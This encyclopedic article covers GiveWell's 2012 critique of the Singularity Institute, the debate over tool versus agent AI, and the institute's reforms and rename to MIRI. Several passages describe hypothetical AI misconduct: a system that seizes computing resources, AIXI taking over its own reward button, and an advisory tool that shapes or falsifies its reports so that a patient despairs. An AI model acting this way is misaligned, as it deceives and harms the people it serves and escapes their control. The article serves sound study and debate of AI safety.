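# The Singularity Institute's response to GiveWell's 2012 critique and its reforms into MIRI

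## The Singularity Institute and GiveWell's critique of May 2012

The Singularity Institute (SI) is the former name of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American charity that works on the dangers of very advanced artificial intelligence. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long essay explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He thought its main argument about AI was wrong and its record as an organisation poor. Over the following year the institute's staff answered him, sold their annual conference, renamed the charity and turned to mathematical research. Some of this had begun before he wrote, so the essay did not cause all of it.

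### The institute and the evaluator

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded the institute in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose stated on its tax forms was at first to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute used "Friendly AI" to mean both an advanced AI whose goals fit what humans want and the research into building one. In February 2011, its staff told Karnofsky that they were laying the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI, and that the project could one day cost several million dollars a year.

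The institute's most visible activities were a yearly conference and a discussion site. The conference, the Singularity Summit, had run since 2006 and drew about 1,000 people. The site, Less Wrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009 for discussion of clear reasoning, had more than 100,000 visitors a month, according to the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). It also hosted the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, which run to more than a million words.

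The Singularity Institute did this work on a small budget. Its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, list expenses of $644,669 for 2010, $955,744 for 2011 and $1,314,099 for 2012. A few rich people supplied much of its income. In February 2011, staff roughly estimated that the investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 received over the previous year.

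According to GiveWell, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started it in 2007 after leaving their jobs and raising $300,000 from former coworkers. For some years they examined charities only in fields chosen in advance, such as international aid, which excluded the institute. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) promised that GiveWell would devote a quarter of its research time, and at least $1 million that donors had already committed, to giving opportunities of any form in any field. People kept asking GiveWell about the institute, and after September 2011 it could no longer reply that the institute was out of scope.

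### Earlier contacts, 2010 and 2011

Karnofsky had given a first opinion in June 2010 in a short GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2010). He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. He planned to attend that year's Summit and learn more.

In the February 2011 interview, he told the staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an AI with the wrong goals could end humanity, but he doubted that this team's work would help. He asked for achievements that an outsider could recognise, such as patents, publications or products in harmless areas like speech recognition. The staff were trying to publish more, but they feared that releasing knowledge useful for building general AI could be dangerous. They also had no immediate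 plans for using more money, so there was little for GiveWell to recommend. When he complained that few impressive people explicitly endorsed them, they named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

So Karnofsky discussed the institute with Tallinn in a phone call in May and about six weeks of emails, which they published (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and that a person with a terminal disease does not wait for a better moment to look for a cure. In the emails, Karnofsky developed the idea that became central to his essay a year later.

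### Three objections to the argument

Karnofsky (2012) posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on 11 May 2012, only on Less Wrong, where he expected everyone interested to see it. He wrote that GiveWell as an organisation declined to recommend the institute, but that the specific arguments were his alone and colleagues who shared his conclusion had not necessarily examined them. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since November 2011, had read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or not yet clearly answered.

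Karnofsky first summarized the argument he was criticizing. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and will act to get the highest score. Nobody will be able to stop it from reshaping the world to suit that rule. Since the things humans value are a tiny part of what is possible, any utility function not designed with great care will be "Unfriendly", and the machine will in effect wipe out humanity. Somebody must therefore develop a theory of Friendliness before the first AGI arrives.

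Karnofsky then assumed, for the sake of argument, that the institute got nearly everything it hoped for. In this scenario, its researchers build an AGI, write a formal argument that its utility function is Friendly, have a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument, and switch the machine on. Even then, he put the chance of an outcome as bad as an Unfriendly AI would bring at more than 90%.

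Karnofsky borrowed an illustration from Wei Dai, a commenter on Less Wrong. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers still prove a scheme secure and later find that the proof or their formal definition of security was wrong. Karnofsky thought an AI could fail in more ways than that. Its utility function might miss the programmers' values, or capture them exactly when the values themselves would lead to terrible results that nobody foresaw. The utility function could also be sound while the machine's model of the world had a flaw that showed up only after it had changed a great deal. By the institute's own reasoning, one small error like these would be enough to cause catastrophe. Karnofsky's intuition was that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this one would mean risking the world on an untested theory.

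Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90% figure. Even if he was right, it follows only that Friendliness theory can reduce the danger by a limited amount. A donor who expects somebody to build such a machine anyway may still value that reduction highly. To argue that the institute was making matters worse, he needed to identify a safer course that it was steering people away from.

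Karnofsky's candidate was what he called tool AI. In his terms, a tool works out options and displays them, while an agent chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and carries them out. His model for a tool was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program does not drive the car, and it has no goal that tricking anyone into taking its route would serve.

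He described the tool and the agent as two sets of instructions that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions score well, while the agent executes A. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can write the tool version instead of the agent version, and he believed that most or all modern software allowed this. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could simply list its candidate answers with a score for each.

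People in and around the institute had discussed "Oracle AI", an AI that only answers questions, but the discussions Karnofsky had seen described a confined machine with goals of its own. A tool in his sense has no goals to contain. It may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but it is not instructed to deceive. Such a tool could also help people think through Friendliness, perhaps making all earlier theory useless, and would let them test a utility function before giving it to an agent.

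Karnofsky had heard three replies in conversation and answered each:

- AGI will come from a program rewriting its own code, and that process must produce an agent. He doubted both halves. Programmers could run a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool at the end, and software able to improve itself in this way would probably already be a powerful tool.
- A tool has to gather data, which is a kind of action. He would hold the data fixed and have the program recommend what to collect next, with humans loosening their control as experience allowed.
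- People racing for power will build agents regardless. Perhaps so, he wrote, but people that reckless would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness either, and the remedy would be security measures against them.

Tallinn had pressed Karnofsky harder than this in 2011. Karnofsky had then sketched a tool as a loop that predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, keeps the best so far, and reports it at the end. Tallinn pointed out that anyone could turn this into an agent by adding a trivial outer program that asks for the best action and performs it. He also thought the prediction step hid all the difficulties, because a system able to predict the world that well might do dangerous things, such as seizing computing resources, while working out an answer. Karnofsky replied that people predict the results of actions without performing them, and that he saw no reason why a computer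 could not. He conceded that a greedy or malicious owner could use such a tool to take over the world, but saw nothing in Friendliness research that would prevent it. By the end, Tallinn put the probability at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would be a tool, would have no side effects and would never help to make another kind of AGI. The discussion ended with each thinking that the other's scenario needed too many things to go right.

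The 2012 essay left that dispute unsettled, but it argued more firmly that the institute had hardly made its case in public. People had often referred Karnofsky to a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which defines an AI as a system that pursues goals by acting in the world, and so assumes the point in dispute. Yudkowsky had come closest to making the case, in an essay arguing that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this argument vague and thought it did not answer the example of ordinary software.

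The last of the three objections was that the institute's scenario depended on more assumptions than it seemed to. It required a sudden jump to AGI from a world much like that of 2012, whereas specialised programs were overtaking humans in one domain after another. Those programs might change the world, or people's ability to think about AGI, so much that earlier theory would no longer be useful. Or there might be no practical distinction between intelligent and Friendly. As far as Karnofsky knew, the only way to judge the intelligence of Apple's assistant Siri was by how helpful people found it. He thought it over 90% likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

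One of the two figures above 90% is the chance of disaster if somebody launches a supposedly Friendly agent; the other is the chance that the whole framework never matters. From these he concluded that the institute's theory would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would be to raise the risk of extinction. He set aside the more familiar doubts, such as whether AGI was near or would be as powerful as the institute believed. He wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if those had been the only objections.

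### The charges against the organisation

Karnofsky's second set of criticisms did not depend on any view about AI. He had read most of the institute's enormous output without finding a clear answer to his objections, and he counted that as evidence of incompetence in a group that wanted to raise awareness of AI risk. He thought its endorsements were weak for claims of such importance. From watching Thiel and Kurzweil, the futurist who had helped to start the Summit, he suspected that both disagreed with the institute's specific views. He also thought the institute had passed up chances to test itself against hard external standards, a complaint he had made to the staff fifteen months before.

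Karnofsky's sharpest criticism concerned rationality. The institute's staff and supporters seemed to believe that they reasoned better than other people, and they were setting up a separate group to teach the skill. Karnofsky had enjoyed the Sequences and disagreed with very little in them, but he did not think they showed superior rationality, just as good essays about basketball do not show that the writer can play. He wanted evidence such as successful companies, prizes or clear innovations. Without it, he feared, the belief gave the staff an excuse to blame disagreement on other people's poor reasoning and to hire only those who shared their assumptions. The staff also seemed to spend most of their time on Less Wrong posts, rationality training and popular books, and little on AI or the theory of Friendliness.

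The institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of that year's $541,080 budget. Karnofsky called this a major failure of hiring or internal controls and wanted a proper public account, though the institute was by then in court to recover the money. *SIAI* (2011), a Less Wrong review by someone with no connection to the institute, drew on the same tax filings. It noted the theft and the heavy dependence on large donors but judged the finances sound, and the reviewer decided to donate.

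The Singularity Institute had already planned some of what Karnofsky asked for. In August 2011 it planned to hand rationality training to a separate organisation, publish audited accounts and have employees keep work logs, using the guidelines of Charity Navigator, another charity rater, as its model. Karnofsky acknowledged that new leaders were working on several of his complaints and expected some improvement. He thought they were too new for him to judge the institute by anything except its past.

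### The tiny chance, and advice to donors

Supporters usually answered these criticisms by arguing that the stakes were so high that even a tiny probability of success made the institute a good investment. Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's mugging, the argument that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit justifies support however weak the evidence.

Karnofsky had explained what he meant in comments under the 2010 blog post, in an exchange with the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Beckstead observed that a vote in a swing state may have a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election, yet nobody calls voting a Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky agreed that small probabilities were not the problem. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number. He objected to cases where he had no sense of the probability beyond "very unlikely" and the supposed benefit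 was so large that he could not settle on a probability small enough to justify refusing. Beckstead answered that one can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it exceeds some modest minimum. This is probably the central disagreement, because a believable minimum for the institute's chance of success would make supporting it an ordinary long shot rather than a Pascal's mugging.

GiveWell's staff had argued more generally, in a series of posts that includes *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, that nobody should take an estimate of the good done per dollar literally unless it is robust. People at the institute had themselves rejected the tiny-chance argument in the 2011 interview, so on this point Karnofsky was arguing with some of its donors.

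He did not want those donors to give up on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. He thought it a promising field for philanthropy and planned to investigate it through GiveWell Labs. But he did not think the institute was entitled to their money just because it was the only group working on a problem. He suggested a donor-advised fund, an account that holds gifts for later grants, with "existential risk" in its name, so that organisations would know the money was available to whoever could use it well. He believed the incentive alone would make withholding money better for the institute's mission than donating, though he did not say that the institute should have no funds at all.

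Karnofsky hoped for one of three results, or some mixture of them. Somebody might produce new arguments that changed his mind, in which case he would probably try to raise money for the institute. Its staff might accept his objections and run a better organisation within a few years. Or they might fail to change, and supporters who agreed with him would take their money elsewhere. He wrote that any of these would be good for the institute's mission, whether or not it was good for the institute itself.

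He could not promise to read every comment, since anyone can write one in a few minutes. But he promised to read and carefully consider up to 50,000 words of reply if the institute's executive director or a majority of its board endorsed them and cleared them for publication. The reply could lower his opinion of the institute as easily as raise it, depending on its quality.

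## The replies by Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, summer 2012

Karnofsky printed Muehlhauser's comment on the draft at the top of the essay. In it, Muehlhauser called some complaints correct, "especially re: past organizational competence". He thought the others, including the part about tool AI, were incorrect, though the institute had not yet answered them clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted the comment in the institute's favour because it made him think the staff were more likely to fix the problems.

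Muehlhauser formally endorsed three replies for Karnofsky to read: his own comment listing recent improvements in management, Yudkowsky's June essay on tool AI, and Muehlhauser's point-by-point reply from July. They totaled 13,940 words, under the 50,000-word limit.

### Yudkowsky on tool AI

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, addressed only tool AI and left the rest of the critique to his colleagues. Karnofsky had suggested that a working tool might make all earlier theory of Friendliness useless. Yudkowsky replied that he would want mostly the same team to build a tool as to build an agent. By a Friendly AI specialist he meant someone who can read the mathematics of a proposed design and see what the machine would do. A machine that only displays plans still needs a predictive model of the world, and its designers must still get it to find the user inside that model. If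 the tool never rewrote its own code, the team could skip the mathematics of self-modification, but he thought that was only one part of the work.

He then examined what "show the user the best plan" would involve. He counted four parts of the loop Karnofsky had sketched for Tallinn in 2011 that nobody knew how to program: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, searching for plans, and explaining the result.

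The search is harder than it looks in the loop, because no program can check every possible action. Even route planners don't check every route, and some of the faster ones accept a route within a known margin of the best. On open-ended problems, the answer will depend on which plans the search finds easily as well as on the scoring rule. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. A computer can work out what any sequence of turns does to the cube, yet it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People managed this by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing new software. A tool that plans better than people would have to do original research of this kind, so Karnofsky could not assume that it would just run a human-like method of prediction on faster hardware.

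Explaining the result is difficult too. If a user asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, the user may have no way to check the claim. Yudkowsky expected that after a dozen answers taken on faith, the designers would require plans to be understandable, and the program would then have to choose its words by their effect on the reader.

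He illustrated the danger with a case from a commenter, Viliam Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that there is none, that the patient will soon die, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

A comment in the Less Wrong discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* explains why a machine would score this as a success after predicting that there was no cure. If the designers ask for the cheapest technically correct answer, naming a real treatment carries the price of that treatment. Predicting death costs nothing, and the prediction comes true because the patient hears it. The suicide itself earns no points, so the machine doesn't need a goal of killing anyone.

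Other scoring rules fail differently. If the designers reward good outcomes instead of accurate statements, the machine may tell the patient something false because believing it leads to an outcome that scores well. If they reward the patient's happiness, the machine may recommend drugs.

The example does not show that every tool of the kind Karnofsky described would be dangerous. He wanted the program to display its calculation, and a patient who saw "this works because you will kill yourself" would reject the plan. The danger arises only if the program predicts how the reader will react and chooses its report accordingly. Yudkowsky's case depends on his claim that useful explanations of very complicated plans need that kind of prediction. In a comment under Karnofsky's essay, he wrote that he did not completely deny that tools might be safer than agents, but he said that designing a safe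 tool was not much easier.

Karnofsky had also complained that the institute published almost nothing about tools. Yudkowsky answered that the idea had not been obvious to others who had thought about AI, including the pioneers John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good. The leading textbook, co-written by Peter Norvig, had three and a half pages on AI risk and Friendly AI but did not propose tools. Kurzweil's solution was to merge humans with machines, and several other researchers had each called the institute silly for ignoring a different solution. A commenter replied that two well-known researchers, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, did expect tools. The list is a fair answer to the charge of negligence, though it has no bearing on whether tools are safer.

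Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally makes suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's permission, a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's input, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Designers involve a person when doing so is worth the delay, and often it is not. These examples are evidence against Karnofsky's belief that software usually runs as a tool, but they don't settle his more important claim that programmers could run almost any of it that way.

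Finally, Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know that a carefully checked Friendly AI would still have a 90% chance of ending in disaster. He agreed that a proof alone would not make a machine safe, since most goals that look plausible and can be proved stable would still lead an AI to kill everyone. The hard part was choosing the right thing to prove. But human wishes are not infinitely complicated, and he saw no reason to be sure that a hundred of the best people would miss something. He would be fairly relaxed with two hundred years to work and no penalty for wrong guesses. By adding that last condition, he conceded much of Karnofsky's point, because Karnofsky worried that the builders would get no chance to guess wrong and try again.

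### The exchange over AIXI

Yudkowsky had challenged anyone to specify a safe tool, promising to show a neutral judge how its mathematics would go wrong. Karnofsky responded in the comments with AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Its definition is exact, but nobody can run it because it would need unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky said that Hutter, after talking to the institute's staff, had come to agree that AIXI would kill its users and seize its own reward button.

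Under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky set out his proposal, which assumed that someone had found a practical approximation of AIXI. A program would use Hutter's equation to calculate the best policy, print it in readable form, and answer questions such as "What will be its effect on ___?" It would print and answer by fixed procedures, with no utility function guiding them, and would contain no instructions for carrying out the policy. Its users would inspect the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry it out by other means. After enough successes, they could automate more of the process. Karnofsky thought this was better than working out a theory of Friendliness beforehand, because people could learn from experiments.

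Yudkowsky saw a problem in the first step. AIXI predicts only its own inputs, a stream of ones and zeros. The programs that make the predictions might represent the world as atoms, as quantum fields or in some form no human would recognise. Designers can therefore set AIXI to maximise some feature of its input, but not anything in the outside world. He regarded this as an unsolved problem even in a toy universe such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Nobody could yet specify a machine that would work out the rules and still reliably pursue a goal such as making gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid.

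His second objection was that every plan has too many effects to list, so the program has to choose which ones to report. If a plan would free a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music, a program that has no information that people value music might leave this out. Reporting the effects that matter therefore requires much of the same information about human values that an agent would need.

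Karnofsky replied that he had used AIXI for clarity and was not recommending it. He accepted that these problems sounded hard in the abstract, but said that programmers solved versions of them all the time. He gave the example of Google Maps, which has limited inputs and does not reason as he does, yet makes good predictions about the outside world and displays them in a form he can understand. For all existing software, he argued, building an interface and testing the program is easier than proving the program safe. He asked why the reverse should be true for AGI.

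Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis", in which each player insists on a favourite comparison. The economist Robin Hanson compared AI to the farming and industrial revolutions, Kurzweil compared it to steady trends in computing, and Karnofsky compared it to Google Maps. Yudkowsky thought a better comparison for opacity was the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could easily say why it recommended a film. He planned to keep parts of his own AI understandable to its programmers and expected this to be perhaps 30% of the total difficulty.

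Karnofsky guessed that the Netflix team did have good interfaces for seeing why their program made its choices. He asked for examples of existing software where the tool approach had failed and proof in advance had worked. One reader offered cryptography and the space shuttle's navigation code. Another replied that cryptographic security proofs often fail in practice, because an attacker can learn a key from the time a chip takes or the heat it gives off. This brought the discussion back to the illustration Karnofsky had borrowed from Wei Dai.

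Yudkowsky had shown that the proposal did not work as written, but not that proof in advance was the better way to build AGI. When the exchange stopped, Karnofsky still did not see why the institute preferred that approach.

### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser (2012) answered the rest of the essay on 10 July in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard, adding that a machine's values might change for the worse as it revised its picture of the world, or that the idea of Friendly AI might be incoherent. But he thought that not trying was worse, because an Unfriendly AI would then be almost certain. On this view, Karnofsky's first objection showed only that the theory could reduce the risk but not remove it, as the institute had always maintained. The objection could count against the institute only if there was a safer alternative, so it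 depended on his second objection, about tools.

Karnofsky disagreed. Even if tools turned out to be no safer, he wrote, there might be other approaches nobody had yet thought of, and the institute was promoting one he considered highly dangerous. Muehlhauser replied that a goal-maximising agent was just one option under consideration, and that his proposed team would help decide which approach was best. He added that they seemed to be talking past each other. They were, because Karnofsky was judging the theory the institute had been promoting, while Muehlhauser was defending a team that might later abandon that theory.

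The third objection was that the institute's scenario needed too many assumptions, including a sudden jump to AGI. Muehlhauser offered a case without the jump:

1. Machines will eventually do most tasks, because they are easy to copy and modify.
2. They will not necessarily do things that people like.
3. Research can improve the odds that they do.
4. It should start now, because the problems may take a long time to solve and the market rewards building AI more than making it safe.

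The argument allowed for a fast change but did not require one. If hardware ran far ahead of software, for instance, the world might go from one autonomous AI to 10 billion as quickly as people could copy the program. This answers the complaint about the sudden jump. It gives less support to Friendliness theory, because someone who accepts all four steps could still prefer other research.

Muehlhauser conceded more about the organisation itself. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and that it lacked impressive endorsements, which he said it had not tried very hard to get. He wanted to test the institute against quick results wherever possible, but he thought that commercial products would distract from its mission and that forecasts thirty years ahead could not give quick feedback. He believed the staff were more rational than most people, but that they, himself included,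 had often overestimated how rational they were.

Muehlhauser and Karnofsky still disagreed about what would count as evidence. Muehlhauser wrote that rationality predicts success only weakly. Karnofsky thought it was a strong predictor among people as privileged as the institute's supporters, and Muehlhauser answered that the studies finding a weak link were of privileged Westerners. Another commenter suggested that such studies mostly test whether people avoid well-known errors of judgment, which may not be the errors that ruin projects.

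Karnofsky had also asked why the staff did so little research on AI. Muehlhauser answered that research needed at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem. He said the institute first had to attract both, through Less Wrong, the Summit and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's popular fan fiction. The explanation is plausible for an institute that spent less than $1 million in 2011, but donors could not tell from it when the preparation should end.

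Muehlhauser opposed moving donations into a donor-advised fund. He accepted that the institute should close if somebody built a more effective and equally flexible organisation, but he thought it would be easier to reform the institute, which already had donors, staff and experience. Reform would also cost money. He warned that the charity administering such a fund could legally ignore a donor's wishes. Karnofsky replied that large providers such as Vanguard and Fidelity were unlikely to do so, and Muehlhauser agreed after looking into it. The exchange did not resolve whether withholding money from the institute would help its mission.

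### The standard for a broad mission

Karnofsky mainly replied that the responses had made the institute harder to recommend. He distinguished three possible missions: building a Friendly AGI, developing a theory that other builders could use, or reducing the risks of AGI in whatever way worked. Several of his criticisms were weaker if the mission was the third, but a group that may do anything useful needs much more trust from donors, so its people and record have to be more impressive. With a narrower task, donors can check whether the group has produced what it promised and compare it with others attempting the same thing. Muehlhauser had offered the Sequences, the Harry Potter story and the Summit as achievements, and Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough.

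Karnofsky also wanted to judge the institute against every charity asking for donations, not just other groups working on existential risk. He did not accept that reducing existential risk should dominate all other aims. Muehlhauser had argued that AI was the most important of these risks because a Friendly AI could prevent all the others. Karnofsky observed that this showed how good success would be, but not how likely a donation was to bring it about.

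Wei Dai asked Karnofsky to describe an organisation that would meet his standard for the broad mission, and to estimate the chance that one would appear within five or ten years if donors put their money into funds instead. Muehlhauser also wanted an answer. The question was a good one for donors who had already decided to focus on AI risk, since they had to choose between giving to the institute and waiting. Karnofsky's comparison made more sense for GiveWell, which could recommend any charity.

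### Tools and agents in the 2020s

The chatbots of the early 2020s were closer to Karnofsky's picture than to the institute's. Developers trained them to predict text and then tuned them to follow instructions. They answered questions on almost any subject, and nobody had given them an explicit utility function to maximise in the world. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), a forum discussion, credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing this.

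One participant in the discussion recalled an example from MIRI's Nate Soares, in which a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the room to make sure the cauldron is full. A language model would probably just fill the cauldron. Understanding an ordinary request was one of the four parts of the problem that Yudkowsky considered unsolved, and developers made great progress on it by training models on human writing, without a theory of Friendliness. They also worked largely by testing and adjusting, as Karnofsky had expected.

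Modern chatbots lack the transparency that Karnofsky had expected from a tool. In the AIXI exchange, Yudkowsky had told him to train a neural network and then ask why it classified something as it did. Chatbots are very large neural networks, and their developers can explain only part of what happens inside them. A model can write out reasons for its answer, but they may not match the calculation that produced it.

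The systems also did not remain tools. Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems limited to advising people would be less capable and less valuable than systems that act on their own. By 2025 and 2026 the leading companies were selling their models as agents that write and run code, operate other software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The basic method is close to the trivial outer program that Tallinn described in 2011, but it also returns the result of each action to the model.

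The companies that built agents also hired researchers to make them safe. This counts against Karnofsky's answer to the argument about a race, because he had expected the people who built agents to be too reckless to bother with safety theory. He had changed his mind about much of this by 2016.

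## Reforms, the sale of the Summit and the turn to mathematics, 2011 to 2014

Muehlhauser first answered the criticisms of the institute's management in a comment under Karnofsky's essay in May 2012. He listed what had changed since September 2011, when the institute hired him as a research fellow and Louie Helm as director of development. The staff had finished or started all of these changes before the critique appeared.

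### Management before the critique

According to Muehlhauser, before September 2011 the institute had no strategic plan, no working donor database and almost no record of what its projects cost, and it had ignored its accountant's recommendations. By May 2012 it had the database and a plan that the board had approved. Staff kept work logs, tracked the cost of major projects and published monthly progress reports. They were still looking for a good bookkeeper and finishing a new website. Muehlhauser thought these changes showed only that the institute was at last reaching basic competence.

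Some of the improvements had begun earlier. Amy Willey, whom the institute hired in December 2009, started monthly board meetings in February 2010 and monthly financial reports that December. She also tracked the Summit's expenses and helped cancel programmes that achieved little for their cost.

Yudkowsky added that none of this could have happened on the budgets of earlier years, or if donors had waited to see improvements before giving. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, writing that most of the changes had cost very little. A list of the institute's research problems, for example, had taken him 16 hours. The others cost less than things the institute had already chosen to pay for, such as apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows. He had no management experience, so he read what experts recommended, asked people who had solved the same problem, and followed their advice. When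 he phoned the institute's advisers, most of them said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Donor databases and proper bookkeeping were both covered in *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and he blamed their absence on "a gap in general rationality". As an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate.

Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant money was the only problem. He had known he could not run the organisation, and the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either. But donations had kept it going long enough to find Muehlhauser, and had paid to keep him on before anyone knew he would become director. Another commenter said Yudkowsky had read a similar guide in 2000, when he was founding the institute, so the advice was no use without somebody to carry it out.

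Muehlhauser's account largely supports Karnofsky's charge, since he too thought the institute had reasoned badly about its own affairs. Yudkowsky's point is a fair objection to cutting off all funding, but Karnofsky had not proposed that. It is also of little use to donors, because nobody could have told them in 2010 that a capable manager was about to arrive.

### The theft and the accounts

Muehlhauser also reported that the institute had won stipulated judgments (court orders on terms both sides accept) for much of the stolen money and had court dates coming up to seek the rest. Staff had merged its bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly.

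Muehlhauser dated the theft to 2010, whereas Karnofsky put it in 2009. The earlier date is better supported, because *SIAI* found the loss in the institute's tax form for 2009. Muehlhauser did not join until 2011 and mentioned the year only in passing.

The institute planned an audit in August 2011, but MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an auditor's report only for each year from 2016 on. For each year from 2012 to 2015, it lists an independent accountant's review. In a review, the accountant questions the managers and looks for figures that seem wrong. An auditor also tests the figures against bank records and other evidence, so an audit protects better against another theft.

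### From three activities to one

In 2011 the institute did research, taught rationality and ran the Summit. By early 2013 it had given up teaching rationality and sold the Summit.

The rationality training went to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which the institute had been planning since August 2011. In its *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the institute asked donors to help finish launching CFAR. CFAR held five workshops in 2012, including one for entrepreneurs and one for mathematically gifted young people, according to the institute's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012). By January 2013 it was a separate charity that raised all its own money, and Anna Salamon had left the institute's research staff to run it. The spin-off dealt with one of Karnofsky's complaints, but he had known in May 2012 that it was planned.

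In the August 2011 plan, the institute's staff intended to keep running the Summit, a conference that was beginning to make a profit, and perhaps to expand it abroad. Singularity University, an organisation that teaches business and government leaders about new technology, offered to buy it in late 2011, according to the institute's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), so the offer cannot have been a response to Karnofsky's 2012 critique.

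The decision to accept is harder to date. In the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute decided in mid-2012 to negotiate, and provisionally decided to cut back its outreach if the sale went through. Otherwise it would have kept running the Summit. "Mid-2012" could mean just before or just after the critique. Karnofsky's complaint that the staff spent too little time on AI may have made the offer more attractive, but Muehlhauser did not mention it as a reason.

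Singularity University (2012) announced its purchase of the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the singularity.org domain on 6 December 2012, though people often date the sale to 2013. The institute agreed to find another name. Most of the money went into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers, which the institute could not spend on daily operations.

Neither side announced a price. Tax data collected by ProPublica show income from "sales of assets" of $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, after none in the previous two years. Some or all of this $698,130 may have come from the sale of the Summit, but the entries do not include the asset's name.

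The sale also ended a source of income. The institute earned $295,086 from its programmes in 2012, probably most of it from the Summit, and only $1,203 in 2013. Its spending fell by nearly half, to $702,093. Donations rose from $664,211 in 2011 to $1,006,055 in 2012 and $1,329,419 in 2013, so any donations lost because of the critique were more than replaced by others.

The institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January 2013. MIRI said it had deliberately chosen a general name. In its market research, researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and warned that an institute's activities can change. The name also suited the move towards technical research.

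### The first workshop

The institute had tried that kind of research before the sale closed. From 11 to 17 November 2012, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked together in Berkeley on a single mathematical problem. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the main purpose was to learn what size of team worked best and whether the problem was tractable. The participants did better than the organisers expected, and estimated that their result was worth one to three papers.

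The result concerns what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, which matters for an AI that builds or rewrites AIs. Suppose an AI acts only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. To build a more capable successor that follows the same rule, it needs a general argument for the successor's safety, because it cannot check every action the successor will ever take. The argument is that the successor will act only when T proves an action safe, and whatever T proves is true, so everything the successor does will be safe.

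The AI cannot prove the second step. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system T containing ordinary arithmetic can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can prove. For example, because 0 = 1 is false, proving "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel had already shown that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

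The AI could instead give its successor a weaker system that T can prove reliable. But then the successor would have to give its own successor a still weaker one, and so on. MIRI called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

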